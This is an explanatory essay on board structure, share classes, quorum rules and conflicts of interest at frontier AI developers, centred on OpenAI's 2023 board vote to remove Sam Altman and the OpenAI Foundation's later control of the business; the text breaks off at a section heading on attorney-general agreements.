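# Board structure, quorum and conflicts of interest at frontier AI developers

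## Boards, owners and legal forms at the main AI developers

A few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI business, xAI, in February 2026. Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, who supervises them, and who can remove them. At most companies these rules matter mainly to investors, but at AI developers they also matter to outsiders, because the boards and executives decide when a model is safe enough to release.

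A few people decide both how fast to sell and how much risk to accept. Holding a model back for more testing costs revenue and may let a competitor take the lead, and the people who would have to order the delay often own shares that would lose value. Whether a delay happens therefore depends heavily on who can outvote or replace them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, "when those interests collide, who actually gets to say no?"

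### Directors, officers and shareholders

A board of directors is the group with legal authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions (acquisitions, new share issues, executive pay), and oversees the rest. Executives run the business, while directors typically meet a few times a year and depend on the executives for most of what they know.

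Officers are the senior executives whom the board appoints, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and they make the daily decisions. Shareholders own the stock. They elect the board and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger, but they cannot give an officer orders.

One person can be an executive, a director and a shareholder at once. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus (the disclosure document for a public share sale), lists Musk as chief executive, chairman of the board and holder of about 82% of the votes after the sale. Gwynne Shotwell, the chief operating officer, also has a board seat, but Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, does not. Ira Ehrenpreis, a venture capitalist, is a director with no job in management. As is conventional, SpaceX's board oversees the handling of risk, while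 management assesses the risks and puts the controls in place.

Under that division, it is unclear whether releasing a powerful new model is a large decision for the board or daily business for the officers. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that such a question go to the board.

Directors and officers owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. They also owe it a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own or that of another business they own. In Delaware, where OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated, judges rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors with no personal stake made in good faith, even if the result was disastrous. A charter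 can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. The duty of loyalty also covers extreme neglect. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A shareholder could make a similar claim about model safety, but directors who set up a monitoring system and pay attention to its reports have usually met their duty.

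### Charters, share classes and committees

The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, is the founding document that a company files with a state government. Amending it normally takes a vote of the board and another of the shareholders. The bylaws are the internal rules on matters like notice of meetings, and a board can often rewrite them alone. The charter prevails where the two conflict, so it matters which document contains a rule. Under SpaceX's charter, only holders of its Class B shares can remove Musk from the board and from his position as its chair. The board's power to create new committees is in the bylaws.

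The charter also creates share classes, each with its own voting rights and economic rights (claims on dividends and on the proceeds if the company is sold). Founders who want to raise money without losing control commonly sell shares with one vote each and keep shares with ten. The founders of Alphabet and Meta did this, as did Musk at SpaceX.

Anthropic has pulled votes and money further apart. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes:

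- Class A, which the public buys, has one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights and almost no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners. (OpenAI has a Class N too, and the two are unrelated.)
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects a majority of the board and has no economic rights.
- Class F is a single share, also without economic rights. It carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and belongs to the Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders.
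- Class E goes to other employees and votes only on a few matters.

Large investors tend to be wary of such designs. In a German-language commentary, *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist*, Stuart Riddick of the fund manager Aberdeen argues that votes should generally follow economic ownership. He grants that founder control can make long-term investment possible, and that a mission may deserve protection when a company's decisions affect many people besides its shareholders. Investors' wariness is reasonable, because a structure that protects a mission also protects whoever interprets it, and experts disagree about what safety requires.

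Boards do much of their detailed work in committees of a few directors. The standard committees are audit, which oversees the accounts, compensation, which handles executive pay, and nominating, which proposes new directors. SpaceX announced only these for its listing, with the last two merged. Anthropic has added a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and can halt a model's release.

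A board observer attends meetings without a vote. Observers are usually investors monitoring their investment. Randy Glein of the venture firm DFJ Growth, for example, observed SpaceX's board from 2009 until he became a director in February 2026. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a director of the Foundation but only an observer on the board of the business. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026, has the same two roles. The arrangement keeps both men at some distance from commercial decisions, but it also means they cannot vote against those decisions.

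### What "controlled company" status permits

Nasdaq rules define a controlled company as one in which a single holder, or a group acting together, has more than 50% of the votes for directors. Such a company needs neither a majority of independent directors nor fully independent compensation and nominating committees. Its audit committee must still consist entirely of independent directors, as Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) noted in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*. They also cited a 2024 study by the National Association of Corporate Directors, which found that insiders held a majority of board seats at only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares.

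Companies use the controlled-company exemption to different degrees. Meta qualifies but has kept a mostly independent board. SpaceX used the exemption to put Antonio Gracias, an investor whom the board did not classify as independent, on the committee that handles pay and nominations. Anthropic used it to give its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, a seat on the committee that nominates directors. SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes, while Anthropic qualifies because of a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake.

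A director can also count as independent despite having ties to the company. SpaceX's board found five of its eight directors at listing to be independent, including Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google, which does business with SpaceX and competes with it in AI. The board noted that payments between the two companies had stayed within the limit, which is the greater of $200,000 or 5% of revenue. For a company of Google's size, 5% of revenue is many billions of dollars.

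### Four legal forms

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations. Under the usual American rule, their directors serve the company and its shareholders, and may look after employees or the public to the extent that this also benefits shareholders over time. A board can therefore postpone a dangerous release on the ground that a disaster would ruin the business. It would have more trouble defending a decision to give up profit permanently purely for the sake of outsiders.

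A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of the shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs OpenAI's business, shares its nonprofit parent's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Neither Delaware law nor these purposes fix how much weight each interest gets, and according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, the board decides.

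The PBC form therefore gives directors permission more than it constrains them. A board can lawfully hold back a profitable system because it might harm people outside the company. If the board releases the system instead, a court will accept the decision so long as the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and made a choice that at least one sensible person would approve. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to weigh public interests but does not make them directly accountable for doing so, and gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

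Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law also allows only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares to sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. At a listed company, the threshold is $2 million of stock if that is less. Anthropic's threshold is now $2 million because it went public, whereas 2% would have meant $30 billion of stock at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected when it filed. OpenAI Group is not listed, so the 2% rule still applies there, and at its October 2025 valuation 2% was worth roughly $10 billion. Customers, employees and people injured by a model cannot bring this claim, though they may have others, such as negligence.

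A nonprofit corporation has directors but no owners. It must spend its money on its stated purpose, and the state attorney general enforces this because there are no shareholders to sue. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which became a PBC in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation still appoints every director of the PBC, through special rights that do not depend on the size of its stake.

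People disagree about how that stake affects the Foundation's judgment. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents it as an advantage because the better the company does, the more the nonprofit can spend on its charitable work. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that directors who sit on both boards may be dazzled by the prospect of profit.

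The last form is the purpose trust, which Delaware permits by statute. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a trust of this kind. Its purpose mirrors the company's own, and the company, or shareholders with a large enough stake over a long enough time, can enforce it. Under the arrangement they describe, the company and investors whom the trustees exist to check can take the trustees to court, but the public cannot.

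### The five developers compared

| Developer | Legal form | Listed? | Board | Who elects the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group) | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit parent | No | Nine directors, two observers | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of them |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC with a purpose trust | Yes, since November 2026 | Seven directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four |
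| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary corporation | Yes | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin both have seats | Shareholders, with the founders' ten-vote shares dominant |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Yes | Mostly independent directors | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary corporation (Texas) | Yes, since June 2026 | Nine directors | Class B holders, chiefly Musk, who elect five |

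The figure for OpenAI is the seven earlier directors plus the two bankers whom the OpenAI Foundation named to both boards in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, assuming that nobody has left. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible listing in 2027. SpaceX had eight directors when it listed and gained a ninth, the investor Roelof Botha, days later (*Prominent South African investor joins the board of SpaceX*, TechCentral, 2026).

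At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive can replace most of the board, so directors who tried to dismiss him could lose their seats first. OpenAI and Anthropic have given that power to a separate body. Even then, a board needs enough votes to dismiss a chief executive and enough support outside the boardroom for the dismissal to last. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the votes when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but four days later he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

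## Quorum, majorities and the 2023 vote to remove OpenAI's chief executive

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 relied on ordinary rules about how many of them had to take part and how many had to agree. Most of these rules come from Delaware law, and they apply, with some variations, to the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI Group today.

### Delaware's default rules

Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets the quorum for a board meeting at a majority of the total number of directors. A company's bylaws can raise that figure, or lower it to as little as one third unless the charter rules this out. Once a quorum is present, a majority of the directors present decides, unless the charter or bylaws require more. Directors may attend by phone or video if all participants can hear each other.

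An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because a motion needs a majority of the directors present, not only of those who vote. If four directors attend, two vote yes and two abstain, the motion fails, as it would if the other two voted no. The chair has no casting vote unless the charter gives the chair more votes than other directors, which Section 141 permits. A company can also agree in advance on how to break ties, as Anthropic has.

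OpenAI's founders argued over tied votes in September 2017, while negotiating a for-profit company with Musk as its main backer. According to the emails in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Ilya Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk and one each for himself and his co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk could then have blocked any proposal with a 3–3 tie but would have needed one more vote to pass one. He replied that he should appoint four directors, which would have given him a majority. He expected to lose control as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

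Empty seats count towards the total, so resignations do not normally lower the quorum. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the only remaining director of a company with three board seats gave himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. The court held that he could not do this alone, because a quorum was two. Another section of the code normally lets the remaining directors fill vacancies even when they are too few for a quorum, and a board without a quorum has to do this before it can do much else.

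Directors can also act without a meeting, by written consent, but every director must sign. This rule lets a single dissenter force a meeting and argue with colleagues before they decide, so the method suits uncontested business. OpenAI's nonprofit board used it in September 2024 to give its Safety and Security Committee its powers, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).

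Section 141 has no minimum notice period for board meetings, so companies set one in their bylaws. Under Delaware case law, every director must receive notice of a special meeting (one outside the regular schedule), and courts have generally treated decisions made at the meeting as void if any director did not receive notice. Regular meetings need no such notice, and nobody has to announce the agenda.

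In November 2012, the directors of the software company Allegro surprised its founder and majority shareholder, Eldon Klaassen, by dismissing him as chief executive at a board meeting. They had settled the matter among themselves beforehand. Klaassen sued, and also used his votes as a shareholder to try to replace two directors. The judge upheld the dismissal in *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), and Delaware's Supreme Court agreed the following year. It reasoned that deceiving a director can give a court grounds to undo a decision but does not make the decision void from the start, and that Klaassen had waited too long to complain.

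A charter or bylaws can also require a supermajority, such as two thirds of all directors, for some decisions. On a board of seven that means five votes, so three directors can block a motion. Whether this helps safety depends on which decisions the rule covers, since it could let three cautious directors stop a model release or three loyal ones save the chief executive's job. Boards have less freedom to impose supermajority rules on shareholders. The National Law Review (2017) reported that a Delaware judge struck down a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required two thirds of the shareholders' votes to remove a director. Section 141 gives that power to a simple majority.

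A committee's quorum is a majority of the directors then serving on it, so a vacancy on a committee can lower its quorum, unlike a vacancy on the full board. The bylaws or the board can reduce the quorum to one third. By default, two members of a three-person committee can meet, but both must agree to make a decision. On a four-person committee, three can meet and two of them can decide. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, so by default both would have to attend and agree. A committee can use most of the board's powers, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve anything that the law reserves for a shareholder vote.

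A nonprofit follows the same rules, with members in place of shareholders, unless its charter provides otherwise. The charter can set the quorum below one third or put someone other than the board in charge.

### How few directors can decide

The table applies these rules to boards of four sizes. "Fewest votes" is the number needed to pass a motion when a bare quorum attends.

| Seats | Default quorum | Fewest votes | Votes needed if all attend | Quorum at one third | Fewest votes at one third | Signatures for written consent |
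| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 11 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

On a seven-seat board, four directors make a quorum and three of them can pass a motion. If the bylaws lower the quorum to one third, three directors can meet and two can pass a motion. Expanding a board from six seats to eight does not change the minimum number of votes needed to pass a motion, but each added seat makes written consent harder to obtain.

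These minimums matter only if directors stay away or do not know about the meeting. A majority that shows up can always outvote a smaller group, and can usually reverse what the group did earlier. But some decisions are hard to reverse. If three directors approve the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), a later vote will not bring back copies that people have already downloaded. Dismissing a chief executive is easier to reverse than that, since the board can rehire him, but the dismissal may already have started a crisis.

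Vacancies also give individual directors more power. If a seven-seat board loses three directors, all four who remain must attend to make a quorum. Any one of them can then stop business by staying away, and if all four attend, three votes are enough to pass a decision. Such a board can act within hours if its members agree, whether to halt a dangerous project or to approve one that a fuller board would have questioned.

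Economists have studied board size mostly at large listed companies, and mostly in relation to share value. David Yermack's *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors* (1996) compared 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Those with smaller boards had higher market values relative to their assets, and their chief executives faced a more credible threat of dismissal. Theodore Eisenberg, Stefan Sundgren and Martin Wells (1998) found a similar pattern in the profits of several hundred small and midsize Finnish firms. The usual explanation is that directors on large boards leave monitoring to one another and find it awkward to speak against the chief executive.

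In *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?* (2008), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen studied 8,165 yearly observations of companies from 1992 to 2001. They found that company value fell with board size at simple companies and rose with it at complex ones, which need more kinds of advice. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a company in trouble may add directors.

Shijun Cheng's *Board Size and the Variability of Corporate Performance* (2008) may contain the most relevant result for AI developers. Among 1,252 American companies from 1996 to 2004, those with larger boards had steadier share returns and profits. Cheng's explanation is that larger groups have to compromise more and so avoid extreme decisions. Someone worried about catastrophic mistakes might therefore prefer a large board, but a small one might be preferable if the main worry is a chief executive whom nobody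 dares dismiss. None of these studies measured harm to people outside the company, and few of the companies in them had boards as small as OpenAI's in 2023.

### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left within seven months, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, in March; and Will Hurd, a former congressman, in July. The other six directors did not replace them. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the president and board chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

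D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever voted to remove Altman. The bylaws that the nonprofit adopted in January 2016, and filed with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), set the quorum at a majority of the directors then in office. The four were a majority of the six directors, so they had a quorum without Altman or Brockman, and the motion would have passed 4–2 if all six had voted. Altman's obvious interest in his own job therefore did not affect the result. Without Sutskever, the three outside directors could not have formed a quorum, and a vote of the full board would have ended in a tie.

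The words "then in office" may also have mattered. Section 141's default quorum is based on all seats, including vacant ones. If OpenAI had kept nine seats after the departures and followed that default, the quorum would have been five, and the four directors could not have met it alone.

The board could not dismiss Altman by written consent while he and Brockman were directors, because all six directors would have had to sign. At an ordinary company, directors can dismiss the chief executive but only shareholders can remove him from the board. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its bylaws made the directors its members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. A majority of members could act in writing, without a meeting or notice. Four directors could therefore sign as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, and then, as the whole remaining board, sign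 unanimously to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

The evidence fits that route but does not settle the exact order of events. On Thursday, November 16, the four signed a document ending Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman the next day on a call that did not include Brockman. Minutes later, on a second call, they told Brockman that he was off the board. Brockman wrote on X that he had not known about the meeting. Fortune (2023) called this unusual, since the chair normally decides when a board meets.

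Under the 2016 bylaws, any two directors could call a special meeting, but every director was entitled to 48 hours' notice by phone or electronic message. A call that left out Brockman would not have met that requirement, which is a reason to think that the removal took legal effect through the written documents. OpenAI had changed at least some of these rules by 2023, because the 2016 version allowed no more than seven directors. A lawyer could also have exploited an inconsistency between the bylaws and OpenAI's original charter, which said it would have no members and which prevails over the bylaws. Altman returned before anyone asked a court to decide these questions.

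### Why the directors acted

Most of what is publicly known about the directors' reasons comes from Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial before a jury in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and his lawyers cited the 2023 dismissal as evidence that the nonprofit's directors could no longer supervise the business.

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the events leading to Altman's removal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about him. She attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" concerning honesty and candour, not to a single act. The Daily Journal reported her testimony that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that by then she was used to the board not being told things. McCauley, who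 had served since November 2018 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), described a gradual loss of confidence. Courthouse News quoted her as saying that "smaller interactions" had made her doubt that she could trust Altman.

Sutskever had prepared longest. He told the jury that he had spent about a year collecting evidence and had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He compiled the evidence into a 52-page memo, which accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". He wrote it at the request of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, and sent it only to the three of them, in a self-deleting email. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, recorded in October 2025, he explained that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to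 make them disappear".

Much of the memo relied on Murati's word. Most or all of the screenshots came from her, and Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he had not checked several of the claims with the people they concerned. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the board that reviewed releases for safety, and about what the company's senior lawyer, Jason Kwon, had said on the matter. Sutskever had not asked Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He still believed Murati, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such cases.

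Altman's financial interests were a further concern. Directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*; he said he did not benefit from it. Some directors who voted to dismiss him felt they knew too little about his other investments to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals, Mint reported in April 2026.

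Another explanation is that the directors were fighting over control of the board. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to inappropriate for a director, and he testified that he had discussed her departure with Altman and had at one point supported it. The essayist Gwern, whose comment Willison (2023) reproduced, argued that without Toner the three insiders would have outnumbered the two remaining outsiders and could have appointed whomever they liked. Both sides knew this, in Gwern's account, so they could not agree on anyone to fill the empty seats. The insiders were one vote short of forcing Toner out, though, so they needed either her resignation or the vote of D'Angelo or McCauley. Gwern's account is an inference from the numbers, but it would explain the timing better than concerns about Altman's honesty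 alone, which some directors had held for months.

Altman denied the central charge, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that the conflict came from misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him almost no justification beyond a lack of candour.

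### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no details. Brockman resigned from the company that day. Murati and other executives soon told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Negotiations over Altman's return went on through the weekend.

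Sutskever recalled in his deposition that, at a meeting with the directors, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be against its mission. Toner answered that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Legally she had a point, since the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's purpose and not to the survival of its business. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

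On Sunday night the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power but had no seat on the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees (over 90% of the staff, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, 2024) signed a letter threatening to accept this offer unless the directors resigned.

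Murati's name was the first on the letter, and Sutskever signed it too. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that he told the jury he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed. In his deposition he denied having worried about the value of his shares, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The signatures therefore reflected both loyalty to Altman and fear of losing that sale and a job.

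Nobody had the legal power to remove the four directors, but Sutskever, Toner and McCauley agreed to leave the board. On November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on a three-member board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. When OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on November 29, it also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, according to Metz (2023). Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

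As part of the settlement, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not a full report. The lawyers had interviewed the former directors and read more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer the accusations. The lawyers found that the directors had expected the change to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the turmoil.

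Stokel-Walker notes that the reasons for the dismissal remain in dispute despite this review. The finding that safety was not the cause depends on a narrow idea of safety. According to the trial evidence, the directors complained of misleading statements about the company's safety procedures, among other things. A board that cannot believe what its chief executive says cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product alarms it. The new directors who commissioned the review also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. This is a reason to want the full report, though it does not make the findings wrong.

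### Weak powers or a weak explanation

Some observers concluded that the board had never had much practical power. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of Altman's return, noted that the directors answered only to themselves so that they could resist investors who wanted quick profits, and judged that this design now seemed unworkable. The directors controlled the nonprofit, but the business depended on its staff and on Microsoft's money and computers, and the staff and Microsoft had both sided with Altman. If the directors had held out, they might have kept their full legal authority but lost almost all of the company's employees.

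Others blamed the directors. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that a board replacing a chief executive should aim for an orderly transition and that this one had produced chaos. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons and called the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever, who had voted for it, said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. On this account, the decision could have lasted if the four directors had documented their case, prepared a successor and told Microsoft beforehand.

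The behaviour of the two best-informed executives counts against this second view. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and Sutskever had written it up. Both knew far more than any public statement could have contained, yet both signed the letter. A better explanation would not have removed the threat of mass resignations or the offer from Microsoft. The directors also had reasons to say little, because their case relied on private messages from executives who still worked at OpenAI, and some of the evidence was second-hand.

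Still, ordinary employees never saw the evidence, and they might have reacted differently if Murati had defended the decision in public. Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that her own support would legitimize the decision.

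## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business

The nonprofit whose directors dismissed Altman in 2023, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls OpenAI's business. A restructuring in October 2025 narrowed its powers but put more of them in writing and gave two state attorneys general a right to check how the Foundation uses them.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

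OpenAI registered as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Its charter irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes and forbade distributing its income to directors, officers or other private persons. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI said it planned no joint ventures with for-profit companies and no role in developing commercial products, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*.

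By 2019 OpenAI wanted more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Profits above 100 times an investor's stake would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the charitable mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit's own activities shrank, and its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

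In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with a staff working on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had opened a review two months earlier, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own. Delaware's attorney general supervises charities and represents their beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

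OpenAI partly gave way in May 2025. It wrote to Bonta's office that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder in the new corporation (OpenAI, 2025). Pressure from the attorneys general was probably the main reason, but management also wanted to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Three months earlier, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) had reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights for that purpose.

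The deal closed on October 28, 2025, leaving the Foundation with 26% and Microsoft with 27%. The profit caps disappeared, and every holder's shares now gain value in proportion. The Foundation's next tax filing valued its shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to more shares at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake's value rose with OpenAI's valuation, and by September 2026 it was close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI staff that campaigned against the restructuring. The Foundation's percentage shrinks whenever OpenAI Group issues shares to other investors.

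Critics dispute whether 26% was a fair exchange for the profits above the caps. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company, Transformer reported. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction and did not object to it. Outsiders cannot redo the calculation because OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the size of the Foundation's warrant. The warrant gives the Foundation the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

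On the October 2025 figures, a tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion and the Foundation's 26% stake worth $1.3 trillion, not counting the warrant. The coalition worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed over caution. I see the problem slightly differently, because the payoff depends on the price in 2040 and a disaster before then would destroy it. The warrant pays only if the company is extremely successful and costs the Foundation nothing if it merely does well, so it makes a risky strategy look better than a steady one.

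### The shares that appoint directors

The OpenAI Foundation holds all of OpenAI Group's Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors. Ebrahim (2026), who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, argues that the Foundation's 26% stake means it has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but that would be right only if ordinary shares elected the directors.

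The Foundation can remove directors at any time. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI Group's charter also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three people on a board of nine.

If each share has one vote, removing a director whom the Foundation supports would take about nine tenths of the 74% of votes it doesn't hold. Microsoft alone could block the removal by siding with the Foundation. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to 15%, the required fraction would fall to 78%. Shareholders who removed a director would have no say over the replacement, so they would have only a slow veto over directors they dislike. That might make a director hesitate to champion an expensive safety measure, but with these numbers I doubt it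 often would.

The Class N shares also carry a list of vetoes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its governance guidelines or the mission in its charter;
- sell the company or material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for Class B shares issued in acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

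The coalition pointed out that these powers protect whoever sits on the Foundation's board. If those directors were loyal primarily to the business, the powers would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

Another rule makes the chief executive harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Musk's expert witness, found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors. Altman is the only employee on the board, which has had eight other directors since July 2026, so six must agree to dismiss him and any three can block his dismissal. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

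### The attorney-general agreements

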